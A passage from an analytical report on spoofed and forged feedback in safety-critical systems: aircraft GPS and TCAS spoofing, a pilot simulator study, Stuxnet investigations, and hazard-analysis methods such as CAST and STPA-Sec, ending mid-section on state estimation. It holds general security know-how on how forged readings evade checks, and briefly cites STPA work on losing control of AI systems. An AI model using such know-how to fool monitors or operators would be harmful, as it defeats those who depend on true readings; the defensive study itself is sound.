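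The workgroup traces almost all spoofing of civil aircraft to conflict zones. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, observes in *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* (July 2025) that many cases of interference have no connection with such zones. They may both be right, because ICAO's statement covers jamming as well as spoofing.

One air traffic control centre told the workgroup that its controllers filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference in the first seven months of 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 of the 2,021 cases, the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself and a controller had to give the crew headings to fly. There were 36 terrain warnings and eight uncleared climbs.

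Individual events can be hard to classify, such as the GPS interference that disrupted traffic at Dallas Fort Worth airport for about two days in October 2022. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, describes it as a spoofing attack that delayed more than 230 departures. But according to The Wall Street Journal (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found no proof of intentional interference and knew of no spoofing in the United States. Some aircraft went off course and one came too close to another, which is consistent with a false position but does not prove one, so the case is too uncertain to count as deception.

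The crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which killed 38 people on 25 December 2024, belongs with cases of jamming and weapons fire. Kazakhstan's investigators reported in early 2025 that the crew had lost GPS near Grozny and that metal objects from outside had pierced the aircraft. They did not report that the crew followed a false position. RNT Foundation's *ICAO Cites Threats to Civil Aircraft fm GNSS Disruption* attributes the deaths to Russian fire at an unidentified aircraft, but the foundation had no part in the investigation.

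### Aircraft that are not there

ADS-B messages carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent them. A real aircraft can broadcast a false position, or someone on the ground can broadcast a position for an aircraft that does not exist.

Real aircraft now broadcast false positions every day near conflict zones because their satellite navigation receivers are being spoofed. A controller with radar may see the same aircraft in two places and can trust the radar. Where ADS-B is the only surveillance, the controller has only the false position and, if they believe it, might turn another aircraft away from empty sky and towards the real traffic.

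A collision-avoidance system is harder to deceive. Airliners carry TCAS, which sends a signal to the transponder of each nearby aircraft and calculates the distance from the reply. It first issues a traffic alert and, if the other aircraft comes closer, an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots must follow within seconds. A false ADS-B broadcast is not enough to trigger these alerts, and OPSGROUP reports that TCAS still works normally at short range during GPS spoofing. To create a false aircraft, an attacker would have to respond to the TCAS signals with replies that imitate an aircraft on a collision course. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safety vs. Security* that these replies have no authentication either. They judge that only a state could carry out such an attack over a large area, although a smaller group might manage it locally.

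Such attacks are known from research and simulation. False collision-avoidance commands have also occurred in service, apparently by accident. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National airport received TCAS alerts with no other aircraft nearby. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing that government tests of counter-drone equipment had caused them. If so, the feedback was faulty rather than deceptive, but the incident shows that a radio transmitter can trigger false alerts.

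Text messages between controllers and pilots have the same weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that someone could send a crew a fraudulent cancellation of its clearance, but it doesn't describe a case.

### Thirty pilots in a simulator

The best evidence on how pilots react comes from *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), in which 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a half-hour route four times in a simulator. The first flight was for practice, and each of the other three contained one attack. None of the attacks used GPS. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber attacks but not which systems would go wrong or when.

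The first attack falsified the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway at 3°. The false beam led to a point 2.05 km further along the runway, which put the aircraft 107 m too high throughout the approach. No alarm sounded. Twenty-six pilots broke off the approach, on average at 930 feet (283 m), little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected by eye and landed. Many pilots recognised the problem only when they saw the lights beside the runway, which show four white lamps to a pilot who is too high. The lights helped because they do not depend on the radio beam, but in fog the pilots would have seen them much later or not at all.

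Nine of the 26 next chose an approach that relies on GPS. That was sensible in the simulator, where GPS worked, but near Beirut or Larnaca it could have replaced one false signal with another.

The second attack created false aircraft that set off TCAS up to ten times in one flight. All but one of the pilots obeyed its commands to climb or descend for as long as they left the commands enabled. On average, they obeyed four or five. By the end, 26 had switched TCAS to a mode that gives no commands, and 11 of these had then switched it off completely. Two pilots returned to the airport they had left. Most had worked out that the traffic was false, partly because a real command comes once a year at most, but there was no checklist for false traffic. Three pilots kept obeying the commands because they thought disabling them was riskier.

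In the third attack, the basic terrain warning told pilots to pull up when they were about 500 feet (150 m) above the ground on a normal approach. The experimenters triggered the alarm directly. A real attacker would have to send the radio altimeter false radar echoes that made the ground seem to rush upwards. Twenty pilots broke off the approach, and ten landed despite the alarm. When the 20 tried again and the alarm returned, 11 switched the system off, eight ignored it and landed, and only one climbed away. That pilot switched it off on the next approach, which makes 12 in all. (One passage of the paper implies 18, but the count of actions gives 12.)

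| Attack | Immediate response | Pilots who switched the system off |
|---|---|---|
| False glideslope | 26 of 30 broke off the first approach | Not applicable, as the transmitter is on the ground |
| False aircraft on TCAS | 29 of 30 obeyed the commands while these were on | 11, and 15 more turned off the commands |
| False terrain warning | 20 of 30 broke off the first approach | 12 |

According to the 2019 version of the study, pilots switched off a safety system in 38% of cases, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with a false TCAS or terrain warning. According to the abstract of the later paper, at least a third of pilots switched off the system in each of the three attacks. For the glideslope attack, this is true only if the count includes pilots who chose another kind of approach.

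Each pilot flew a simple simulator alone, with general-purpose controls and two gaming computers, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this setup. A second pilot might have diagnosed the faults sooner or argued for leaving a system on. The weather was good and the land around the airport was flat, so ignoring a terrain warning was less reckless than it sounds. However, all 30 said they would have treated the TCAS attack the same way in a real aircraft, and 27 said so of the terrain warning. The exact percentages may not carry over to airline service, but pilots there would probably also switch systems off, because this was a reasonable response to a system that kept interrupting the flight with false commands.

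### What crews do now

The workgroup's guidance for crews remains a useful summary of good practice, but it defers to manufacturers and airlines, whose procedures differ. ICAO sent the report to its member states in December 2024.

| Stage | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Before departure | Check a current map of spoofing, set a wristwatch, agree how to respond to each kind of terrain warning |
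| About 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the area | Remove GPS from the flight management computer and any hybrid inertial system, set the clock to run by itself, switch off the look-ahead terrain warning if the airline allows it |
| In the area | Compare position with ground beacons and inertial data, tell the controller, ask for headings if in doubt |
| After leaving it | Wait for perhaps ten minutes of normal readings, restore the settings, avoid approaches that need GPS unless everything works |
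| After landing | Record the event so that engineers reset the receiver fully |

These steps only partly isolate the other systems from the receiver. Removing GPS from the flight management computer does not protect the terrain warning, though many pilots believe it does. Crews also have to remember to restore what they switched off. The workgroup advises tying the reminder to a place on the route rather than a time, because the clock may be wrong.

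The hardest instruction to follow concerns terrain warnings. Crews may learn to disregard a look-ahead warning at cruising altitude, where there is no terrain that high, but they must obey every basic warning at once, because GPS spoofing cannot cause it. The distinction is technically sound, but a pilot has to make it within seconds while a loud voice commands a climb, perhaps for the tenth time that month. The workgroup reports that crews already treat terrain warnings with suspicion and react late. It fears this will undo decades of progress in preventing crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

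The simulator results suggest how quickly pilots can lose trust in a warning. Two-thirds of the pilots climbed away at the first false warning, but only one in 20 did so when it came back. Every warning in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how many pilots would have ignored a true one. The experiment also used the *basic* warning, which crews must always obey. Spoofed GPS cannot trigger it, but false radar echoes could, and a crew that followed the guidance exactly would then obey a false command.

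Obeying every warning also carries risks. A crew that pulls up at cruising altitude can lose speed and stall, or injure unbelted passengers. Lower down, the aircraft may climb into traffic that the controller had placed safely above it. TCAS gives no commands during the escape manoeuvre that follows a terrain warning, so a false warning can leave the crew without collision-avoidance commands just when they need them. The guidance therefore seems right to separate the two kinds of warning, but it relies on pilots to compensate for faulty equipment.

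### Repairing the equipment

The most direct fix would stop a spoofed receiver from corrupting other aircraft systems. ICAO is working on this and on time sources that do not depend on satellites, and expects to finish by 2030. It also wants countries to keep enough ground beacons for aircraft to navigate without GPS.

ICAO estimates that receivers using several satellite systems and two frequencies will enter service between 2032 and 2035. The workgroup expects them to help against spoofing only briefly, because the operators of spoofing transmitters can add the new signals to their broadcasts. ICAO also expects standards in 2029 for a signature on the data from Galileo, the European satellite system. The signature will make it much harder to feed receivers false orbits. But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, so rebroadcasting genuine messages with small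 delays might still shift the calculated position.

Boeing has begun by collecting data. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase strategy that draws on the GPS Event Monitor, a program in the aircraft's maintenance system. The program records which symptoms of interference occurred and where, and sends the data to Boeing. Engineers can use the data to decide which faults to repair first, provided that the recorded location does not come from the deceived receiver.

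The GAO auditors found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks, and that it could not monitor all such interference in real time. Officials blamed the budget. The agency therefore investigates after someone reports a problem, which works when a display goes blank but not when a false position goes unnoticed. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all.

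## Explaining a loss when the records may be false

Investigators of a loss depend on records, and whoever falsified the feedback may have falsified the records too. Logs, display recordings and shift reports often come from the same controller or network that carried the false readings. An analyst using CAST needs these records to work out what each controller believed.

### CAST with suspect records

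In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) sets out CAST in nine steps but limits it to data that investigators have already collected and organised. She leaves the question of whether the data are genuine to the investigation. The table lists her steps and adds a question to each for cases where someone may have falsified the records.

| CAST step | Additional question |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the system and the hazard | Does the evidence of the loss itself come from a suspect component? |
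| 2. Identify the safety constraints | What physical trace does a breach of each constraint leave? |
| 3. Draw the control structure | Which components did each record pass through, and who could change them? |
| 4. List the events that led to the loss | Which events appear only in suspect records? |
| 5. Analyse the physical process | What must the process have done, whatever the records show? |
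| 6. Explain the decisions at each higher level | What did each controller see at the time, as opposed to what the log shows now? |
| 7. Examine communication and coordination | Did two controllers reassure each other with information from one source? |
| 8. Look for changes over time | When did the records and the physical evidence begin to differ? |
| 9. Make recommendations | Would the remedy work with the suspect component under an attacker's control? |

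Leveson does not require analysts to follow this order. When the records are suspect, it makes sense to analyse the physical process before listing the events. Otherwise analysts may accept a false log as the timeline and spend the rest of the analysis trying to explain it.

Suppose staff find water around the tank at 6 a.m., but the controller's log shows ordinary 16-minute cycles for the past eight hours. According to the log, the pump ran for 240 minutes, but its electricity meter, which has no connection to the controller, shows 300. The pump therefore delivered 60 cubic metres, while the drain removed at most 48. The tank holds only six cubic metres, so at least six must have spilled, whatever the level was at the start. This calculation uses nothing from the controller, though it assumes that the meter is correct and the pump delivered its usual flow.

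The calculation shows that the log is wrong but not when it became wrong, which matters for judging the operator. If the screen showed the false levels during the night, the log is good evidence of what the operator believed, though not of the actual water level. If someone rewrote the log in the morning, it is evidence of neither, and the operator may have watched the water rise. A copy of the log made in the middle of the night or a colleague's testimony might establish which happened.

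Leveson advises analysts to assume that most people have good intentions. This is still good advice for understanding an operator misled by false feedback, but an analyst who assumes good intentions of everyone who could have altered a record has ruled out forgery from the start. People may also falsify records after an accident they did not cause. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's later handbook, warns that people often hide important information when an investigation focuses on blame.

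### Nourian and Madnick's analysis of Stuxnet

Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, applied CAST to Stuxnet to see whether the method could have found the weaknesses it exploited. They began with five general threats:

- Controllers receive false results.
- The equipment carries out the attackers' commands instead of the operators'.
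- Malicious operations stay hidden from the controllers.
- Nobody can see what the centrifuges are really doing.
- Results arrive late.

They then drew the plant's control loops in layers, from the operator's screen down to the controllers for speed, enrichment and sensors. They identified 16 loops and 35 more specific threats, and concluded that five of the loops were mainly responsible. The main gap was that nothing verified the results components reported to one another. The components also did not authenticate one another's commands or check that the software in the controllers was genuine.

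This adds to analyses based on failures, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a common technique that lists the ways each component can fail and the consequences. In one of the five loops, a malicious speed command arrives from an authorised source and healthy equipment carries it out. Nourian and Madnick argue that FMEA would find no fault there, whereas analysing the loop reveals that nothing checks the command. The argument is sound, but they did not carry out an FMEA for comparison and only suppose that the plant "probably" had one.

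Nourian and Madnick's analysis owes much to hindsight because they derived their threats partly from what Stuxnet did. The results predictably include Stuxnet's methods, and only one of the five general threats, late results, was not part of the attack. A fairer test would give the plant's design to analysts who had never heard of Stuxnet, just as neither team in the fertiliser plant comparison knew about the fire. Nourian and Madnick conclude in the abstract of their journal version (2015) that the approach can identify such threats at the design stage, but an analysis of a known attack cannot establish that.

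Nourian and Madnick's analysis also depends on a plant they partly assumed. They describe a module that lets operators check each result against a simulation, yet they later blame the design for not verifying results. They discuss the attack on the rotors' speed but not the overpressure attack, which Symantec and Langner had both described the year before. They write that most of the centrifuges broke down, although the usual estimate is that about 1,000 did, at a plant that had several times as many.

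Their analysis stops at the operator's loop, whereas CAST continues up to managers, suppliers and regulators. Langner believes the attackers got in through contractors, who carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant and connected them to its most critical systems. A fuller analysis would cover who was responsible for checking the contractors' equipment and why the checks did not work.

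To close the central gap, Nourian and Madnick propose a module that simulates each requested operation and compares the prediction with the reported result. This remedy needs more care than they give it, because the check would have passed during the speed attack. The operators wanted 1,064 revolutions a second, so the simulation would have predicted 1,064, and the controller's memory still held the old speed, which was also about 1,064.

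Such a check would have worked only if the speed measurement had bypassed the infected controller. Nourian and Madnick also recommend a secure link between sensors and controllers, but in this attack the malicious code was in the controller itself. Their requirement to verify the controllers' software addresses the attack more directly.

### A wrong explanation that fits the model

In STAMP, an analyst often explains an unsafe command by an error in the controller's model of the process it controls. William Young and Nancy Leveson (2014) used Stuxnet as an example. In their account, the automated controller's model showed the centrifuges turning more slowly than they were, so the controller ordered them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed.

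In Langner's forensic account, the attack code suspended the controller's legitimate program and issued the speed commands itself, while any operator watching the speed would have seen normal values. The legitimate program was not running, so it did not order more speed in response to false information.

STAMP can represent the attack if the analyst draws the attack code as a separate controller. This controller had an accurate process model, because it had monitored the true speeds for about 13 days, and it was designed to give the harmful commands. The operators had the wrong process model, and their unsafe control action was failing to stop the centrifuges.

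The two explanations lead to different remedies:

| Measure | If false readings misled the legitimate program | If attack code issued the commands |
|---|---|---|
| A second speed sensor connected to the same controller | Could correct the program's belief | No effect, because the program is not running |
| A speed limit in the controller's program | Blocks the command | No effect, for the same reason |
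| A separate speed sensor with its own display | Shows operators the true speed | Shows operators the true speed |
| A speed limiter that the controller cannot change | Prevents overspeed | Prevents overspeed, but not the run that slowed the rotors |
| Comparison of the controller's program with a good copy, on a clean computer | Finds nothing | Finds the attack code |

An engineer who accepted Young and Leveson's account might reasonably choose the first two measures, but neither would have stopped Stuxnet. Neither would have stopped the overpressure attack, which did feed the program false readings but also kept the program's commands from reaching the valves.

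Young and Leveson offered only a brief illustration, and their argument that prevention need not depend on an attacker's intent does not rest on it. Forensic analysts also made mistakes. Langner's team first assumed that the two attacks ran at the same time, then that the simpler speed attack came first, and both assumptions were wrong.

### Re-running the controller's program

Langner's team had the malicious code, but investigators of other losses may have only the network traffic. *Forensic Investigation of Industrial Control Systems Using Deterministic Replay* (2020), by Walkup, Etigowni and colleagues, describes a method for such cases. A separate computer records the messages to and from the controller. To find out what an unaltered program would have done, investigators run a clean copy of the controller's program in a simulator with the recorded inputs, then compare its outputs with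 the recorded ones. This differs from a forger's replay, which presents old readings as current.

Walkup and colleagues tested the method with a real Allen-Bradley controller that ran a simulated chemical reactor. The simulator issued a warning if an output differed from the expected value by more than 1% of its range, and an error if it differed by more than 10%.

| Test | What happened in the reactor | What the comparison showed |
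|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | No attack | 58 warnings and two errors among 40,060 log entries |
| Altered controller program | The inlet valves stayed open, the outlet valves stayed shut, and the tank exploded while the display hid the attack | Large, lasting differences, including a purge valve that should have opened |
| False commands from the operator's computer | The purge valve opened and wasted raw material while the display hid its position | Almost no difference |

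False alarms affected no more than 0.3% of log entries in any test. Most occurred when an output changed quickly and the simulator was slightly out of sync.

The comparison did not reveal the false commands because the controller responded to them exactly as its program required. But the simulator also tracks which inputs influence each output. When the researchers used it to trace what had opened the purge valve, the simulator narrowed about 50,000 log entries to three. In one of them, the operator's computer had set the target pressure to zero, which a real operator would be very unlikely to do. An investigator can use this function only if they already suspect a particular valve, command or computer.

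False sensor readings cause the same difficulty. If someone changes the tank's level reading from 2.5 m to 0.9 m before it reaches the controller, both an unaltered program and the simulator will keep the pump on. The method can therefore detect an altered program but not a false input.

The recorder's position matters, as it does for a live monitor. At Natanz, a recorder between the controller and the operators' screens would have captured only the 21-second loop during the overpressure attack.

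Walkup and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach the recorder and that recording began before the attack. Investigators also need a clean copy of the program, which may be hard to find if the attacker has corrupted the saved copies. Stuxnet showed engineers a copy of the program with Stuxnet's code removed, and investigators might even have been able to use that. The tests covered one controller and one simulated process for 10 to 15 minutes each, so they show that the method is feasible but not how well it would work in a large plant.

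### The tendency to settle on mechanical failure

Investigators may never look for evidence of false records if an ordinary fault seems to explain the loss. After the first safety controller tripped at the Saudi plant in June 2017, the vendor reportedly found a mechanical fault. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant blamed their contractors. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own on Stuxnet in 2010.

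A repair can make things worse, as in a fictional chemical accident that Leveson uses to teach CAST. A level gauge on a storage tank reads too high, so the staff replace it with the gauge from the spare tank. This leaves the spare tank without a working level gauge, and a runaway reaction later takes place there.

It is usually reasonable to blame a loss on an ordinary fault. Centrifuges at Natanz broke at a rate of up to 10% a year. At 10%, a cascade of 164 would lose about 1.4 in an average month. If breakages are independent, a given cascade has about a 16% chance of losing three or more in a month. About six of 36 cascades would therefore lose that many in a typical month without any attack, so one or two extra breakages would not stand out.

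A longer record is more informative. Over six months, the same cascade would normally lose about eight centrifuges, and the chance of losing 17 or more would be about one in 200. A loss that large would justify an investigation but would not prove sabotage, since a bad batch of rotors could have the same effect. The Institute for Science and International Security observes that the rise in total output at Natanz concealed any effect of the losses.

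*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell attacks from faults in systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. The method compares records of the same measurement from the field device, the network message and the application's log. It then checks whether the application processed the value as expected.

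| The three records | The application's processing | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on an abnormal value | As expected | Equipment fault |
| The field device differs from the message and the log | As expected | False data injection |
| Agree | Not as expected | Attack on the program's memory |

Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases with constructed data. The method gave the right answer in the first four, and the fifth was designed to make it fail. In that case, a real fault produced a reading of about 1,972,000, and an attacker changed it to about 1,897,000 in the network message. The method found the mismatch and blamed false data injection, but missed the fault. Investigators would have been right to look for an intruder, but might have left the faulty equipment in service. The cases illustrate the reasoning but give no error rate, and Ahsan and colleagues leave a larger test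 to future work.

An attacker can also make an attack look like a fault by falsifying the value before it enters any of the three records. If someone recalibrates the tank's level sensor, the same wrong level will appear in the field device, the message and the log. If that level is abnormal, the method will classify it as an equipment fault. After an overflow, the investigator could still compare the recorded levels with the amount of water on the floor.

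## Looking for deliberate deception in a hazard analysis

Before a loss, an analyst has to imagine what someone might forge. STPA-Sec extends STPA for this purpose. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents it as a top-down method in which security specialists, operators and experts on the process work out together which states the system must never enter. The early steps are the same as in STPA, but in the last step the analyst adds deliberate actions to the possible causes of each unsafe command.

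### STPA-Sec on the water tank

| Step | Result for the tank |
|---|---|
| Losses | L-1: water damages the building. L-2: the process that the drain supplies stops |
| Hazards | H-1: the level is above 2.5 m. H-2: the level is below 0.2 m |
| Control structure | The controller runs the pump, the operator can override the controller, and a manager decides whether the tank stays in service |
| Unsafe control actions | UCA-1: the controller does not give "stop" while the pump is on and the level is above 1.2 m [H-1]. UCA-2: the operator switches the pump off while the level is below 0.8 m [H-2]. UCA-3: the manager keeps the tank in service while its overflow protection does not work [H-1] |

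There is a little time to react before either hazard occurs. If the level is at 2.5 m and the pump stays on, the tank overflows in ten minutes, and if the level is at 0.2 m and the pump stays off, the tank is empty in four.

The brackets link each command to a hazard. As in any STPA, the wording omits the causes of the commands, so the analysis up to this point is the same for a worn gauge and a forged reading.

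STPA scenarios describe the causes of unsafe control actions. For UCA-1, a plain STPA scenario would be that the gauge has worn and reads low, so the controller believes the level is normal and leaves the pump on. The usual design requirement would be a second gauge, with an alarm when their readings differ by more than 5 cm.

An analyst using STPA-Sec would add a scenario in which the technician who services both gauges lowers their readings by the same amount, so that the alarm stays silent. This scenario leads to a different requirement, that nobody who can change the gauges can also disable the last protection against overflow. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at 2.5 m would meet this requirement if a different team maintained the switch.

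Suppose the plant installs the switch, and the team takes it out of service for two hours every quarter to clean and test it. Plain STPA can cover a gauge fault that begins during a test. The tests take up eight of the year's 8,760 hours, so only about one fault in 1,100 would begin during one, and a plant with little money might accept that risk. But an intruder who can lower both readings and see the maintenance calendar can wait for the next test. Once the pump has started at 0.8 m, the tank overflows in 44 minutes. Locking the pump off during the test would not solve the problem, because the tank would run dry within 24 minutes. The plant therefore needs a second float switch that the team tests on a different day.

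The manager's mistake, UCA-3, starts with the test reports. In a plain STPA scenario, the team forgot a test, no report arrived, and the manager assumed all was well. An automatic reminder for overdue reports would catch this. In the STPA-Sec scenario, someone skips the test but reports a pass on time, so the reminder never goes out. The manager could check the pump's electricity meter, which should show a short power cut at the time of the test, but anyone who knows about this check can switch the pump off by hand for a minute. A stronger requirement is that a second person watches the technician lift the float and sees the pump stop.

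### Whether the attacker's intent matters

Young and Leveson argue that analysts should control a system's vulnerabilities before they study who might exploit them. In one of their examples, friendly fire, a crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy gives the same unsafe command whether its feedback failed by accident or someone tricked the crew. Analysts may never learn an attacker's intent, and they have little influence over it. Threats are also more numerous than vulnerabilities, and a defence built against the wrong attacker may not work against the real one. Young and Leveson consider threats only late in the analysis, when the team understands what an attack could do.

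Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that STPA describes only the system, whereas a security analysis also has to cover what the attacker wants and can do. They extend the objection to STPA-Sec, which in their view does not treat deliberate causes separately. Leaving out the attacker could be a serious omission when analysing false feedback, since a forger can coordinate several signals, wait for a good moment and adapt to a new check.

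The pair of gauges is a fair test of both positions. An analyst who follows Young and Leveson will look for something that keeps the level down *whatever the controller believes*, and will find the float switch without knowing anything about attackers. But an analyst who stops at "the gauge reads low" may choose to add a second gauge, which helps when one gauge wears out but not when an attacker forges both readings together.

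STPA-Sec arguably covers this case already, since it includes tampering with feedback, but in practice the analyst considers each feedback path in turn. The tank now has five: two gauges, the pump's status, the operator's display and the test report. Someone could falsify any one or more of them, which makes 31 cases.

Knowing who can change what makes the analysis manageable. Suppose the gauge technician can change both gauges, the firm that programs the controller can change everything that passes through it, and the float-switch team can change only the test report. The analyst then examines three cases, assuming in each that those people falsify whatever they can change in the way that suits them best. If two of the three might work together, the analyst adds a fourth case.

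Motive is a less reliable guide than access, because an analyst can look up who has access to the plant but mostly has to guess at motive. Altawairqi and Maarek narrow the analysis with profiles of attackers, from beginners with borrowed tools to experts who write their own, though they warn against ignoring other profiles. Few analysts would have thought of gamblers as a threat to the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. Even for the intruder who waits for the float-switch test, the analyst needs no theory of motive, because they can assume that the forgery comes at the worst possible time. The critics' case, though strong on capability, is therefore weaker on intent.

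### What the extensions add

The simplest extension is to add prompts. In 2016, Schmittner and colleagues added guide words for deliberate causes to the last step of STPA-Sec. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives three examples: tampered feedback, intentional congestion of the feedback path, and injection of a manipulated control algorithm. An intruder could tamper with feedback by replacing the tank's level reading, or congest the path by flooding the network so that readings arrive late and the controller keeps acting on an old level. Stuxnet's attack code would come under the last prompt. These guide words make it harder to overlook forgery on a single path, but they don't prompt the analyst to consider attacks that combine paths.

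Altawairqi and Maarek describe STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, as adding a layer of physical components beneath the control diagram. This layer helps analysts find coordinated deception. A control diagram may show separate arrows for the two gauges even though both signals enter the controller through the same input card, so whoever controls that card can make the two readings match.

Altawairqi and Maarek propose combining STPA with attack-defence trees. The attacker's aim, such as making the tank overflow, goes at the top of the tree. The analyst divides it into smaller aims, works out how each could affect the controller, actuator, process or sensor, and continues down to concrete steps such as opening a cabinet. A branch can require several actions together, so the analyst can record that a forger must lower the readings on *both* gauges to keep the alarm silent. The analyst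 also adds defences to the tree, next to the attacks they block.

In SE-STPA, the analyst considers adversaries in a separate step. Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, first tried to include security in the search for causes, using a smart electricity meter as the test case. This had limited success because the analyst had to handle the remaining safety problems and most of the security problems at once. In the final version, the analyst describes each adversary's resources and intent, marks "manipulation points" on the controllers and the links between them, and then assigns each adversary a number of these points based on their capabilities.

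In the tank example, an adversary who controls one point could falsify only one gauge, which would set off the alarm. Falsifying both gauges without setting it off would take two points. This extension deals with coordination more directly than the others do. The analyst still has to judge the number of points, and can get it wrong by drawing the links without checking the components. For example, one point is enough to falsify both gauges if they share an input card.

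Howard also enters the resulting requirements into a formal model, a mathematical description that software can check for contradictions. Such checks are needed because a hazard analysis can contain contradictions. In their example of a steel mill's blast furnace, Altawairqi and Maarek say it is unsafe for the computer not to open the cooling water when the hot-air valve closes, but the constraint they derive forbids the computer to open the water then.

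The data-flow version, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control diagram with a map of functions and the data that pass between them. In *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu et al. (2021) have the analyst consider what happens if each function does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or takes too long. In one of their examples, an attacker bypasses an encryption function, which still returns "a fake OK result". The float-switch test that was skipped but reported as passed is the same kind of deception.

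Yu et al. tried both methods on a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone. One STPA-Sec scenario, malicious changes to the phone's software, corresponded to three in the data-flow analysis: a bypassed function, a forged key and an altered algorithm. The added detail would help a programmer. But STPA-Sec also revealed false feedback in their example, a registration that succeeds while the reply reports a failure. The data-flow version deliberately leaves out what the data mean in use, which is a drawback for finding hazards, because a level reading of 1.0 m is dangerous only if the tank's actual level is different.

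Torkildson et al. and Yu et al. both criticise STPA-Sec for overlooking information leaks, which cause no hazard by themselves. A leak can still help someone prepare a deception. Anyone who can copy a normal 16-minute cycle of the tank's readings has the data needed for a replay, so an analyst looking for false feedback should also consider people who can only read the data.

### How well the methods compare

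There is only weak evidence that any of these methods finds more deception than another. The researchers mostly counted scenarios, and none of the comparisons gave analysts a design with a hidden attack to find. Counts also depend on how finely an analyst divides the scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, wants to give scenarios a formal structure that reduces repetition and lets reviewers find gaps, which might make counts easier to compare.

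*A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses* (Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) compared the work of two engineers given the same 60 hazardous commands from an aircraft system that loads flight plans, databases and software from a portable device. One engineer used STPA-Sec alone and the other had a tool that suggested kinds of attack.

| | STPA-Sec alone | STPA-Sec with the tool |
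|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | 47 | 78 |
| Hazardous commands left without a scenario | 16 | 0 |

Of the 31 additional scenarios, 12 concerned modified systems and five concerned spoofing. The other 14 were about blocked services or eavesdropping, so only about half of the additions had much to do with false data. The engineers came from the same group and had similar expertise, but only one engineer used each method, so the difference could still be due to the engineers rather than the methods. Pereira and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

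The Norwegian study by Torkildson and colleagues used a three-metre model of an autonomous ship, which they had already analysed with STPA and STPA-Sec. They then added five techniques for modelling threats, one at a time, and counted the threats that STPA-Sec had missed:

| Added technique | Further threats |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse the system) | 2 |
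| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

The paper doesn't report how many threats STPA-Sec found on its own, so readers can't tell whether five more is a large improvement. Most of the five threats concerned missing encryption between components, and encryption does not help against a reading that is already false at the sensor.

Torkildson and colleagues also repeated the analysis with security first and safety second. They identified four more needs for secure communication and concluded that this order reveals more safety risks. But they knew the ship from their earlier work, and anyone who analyses the same system again is likely to notice more. A team new to the ship could have tested the order better.

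STPA-Sec did better in a comparison by Wei and Madnick, which also covered only a single case, software updates for cars. According to Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, STPA-Sec identified more hazards than the other method, CHASSIS, but CHASSIS was more suitable for following information through its life cycle.

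More recent work applies the methods to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses plain STPA to examine how people might lose control of AI systems. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) use language models to automate part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that contain machine learning, and they look specifically for false data.

One of their examples is a system for people with diabetes. A meter measures blood glucose every few minutes and sends the reading through a phone to a program in the cloud, which calculates the insulin dose. A falsely high reading could lead to a dangerous overdose. The meter, the phone and the program may come from different makers, and the patient often puts them together, so the program's developer can't foresee every combination.

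SAMD treats every component as a place where false data could enter. It identifies a device's technologies from its documents, searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in them, and has a language model write out the steps of an attack. Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. All the technologies it named were correct, but only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were relevant. Another language model graded the attack scenarios as 95.3% accurate. The longest analysis took just over three minutes.

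Speed is an advantage when vulnerabilities change every week. But these percentages cover only the results SAMD produced, so they don't show how many attacks it missed. Hallajiyan and colleagues write that SAMD finds "all possible ways" to exploit known vulnerabilities, but it retrieves only the ten most recent records for each technology. A technician with permission to recalibrate a glucose meter doesn't need a vulnerability at all, so a search of vulnerability records would probably miss that technician.

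## Calculating which false data a check cannot catch

A hazard analysis can identify people able to change several readings at once, but it doesn't show whether a check on those readings would detect the changes. If the readings obey known equations, an engineer can calculate this. The most common check cannot detect some false data, whatever its alarm threshold.

### The residual test

Much of the theory comes from power grids. A control centre collects more readings than it strictly needs and calculates which state of the grid fits them best. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplest form, it rests on one equation:

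z = Hx + e

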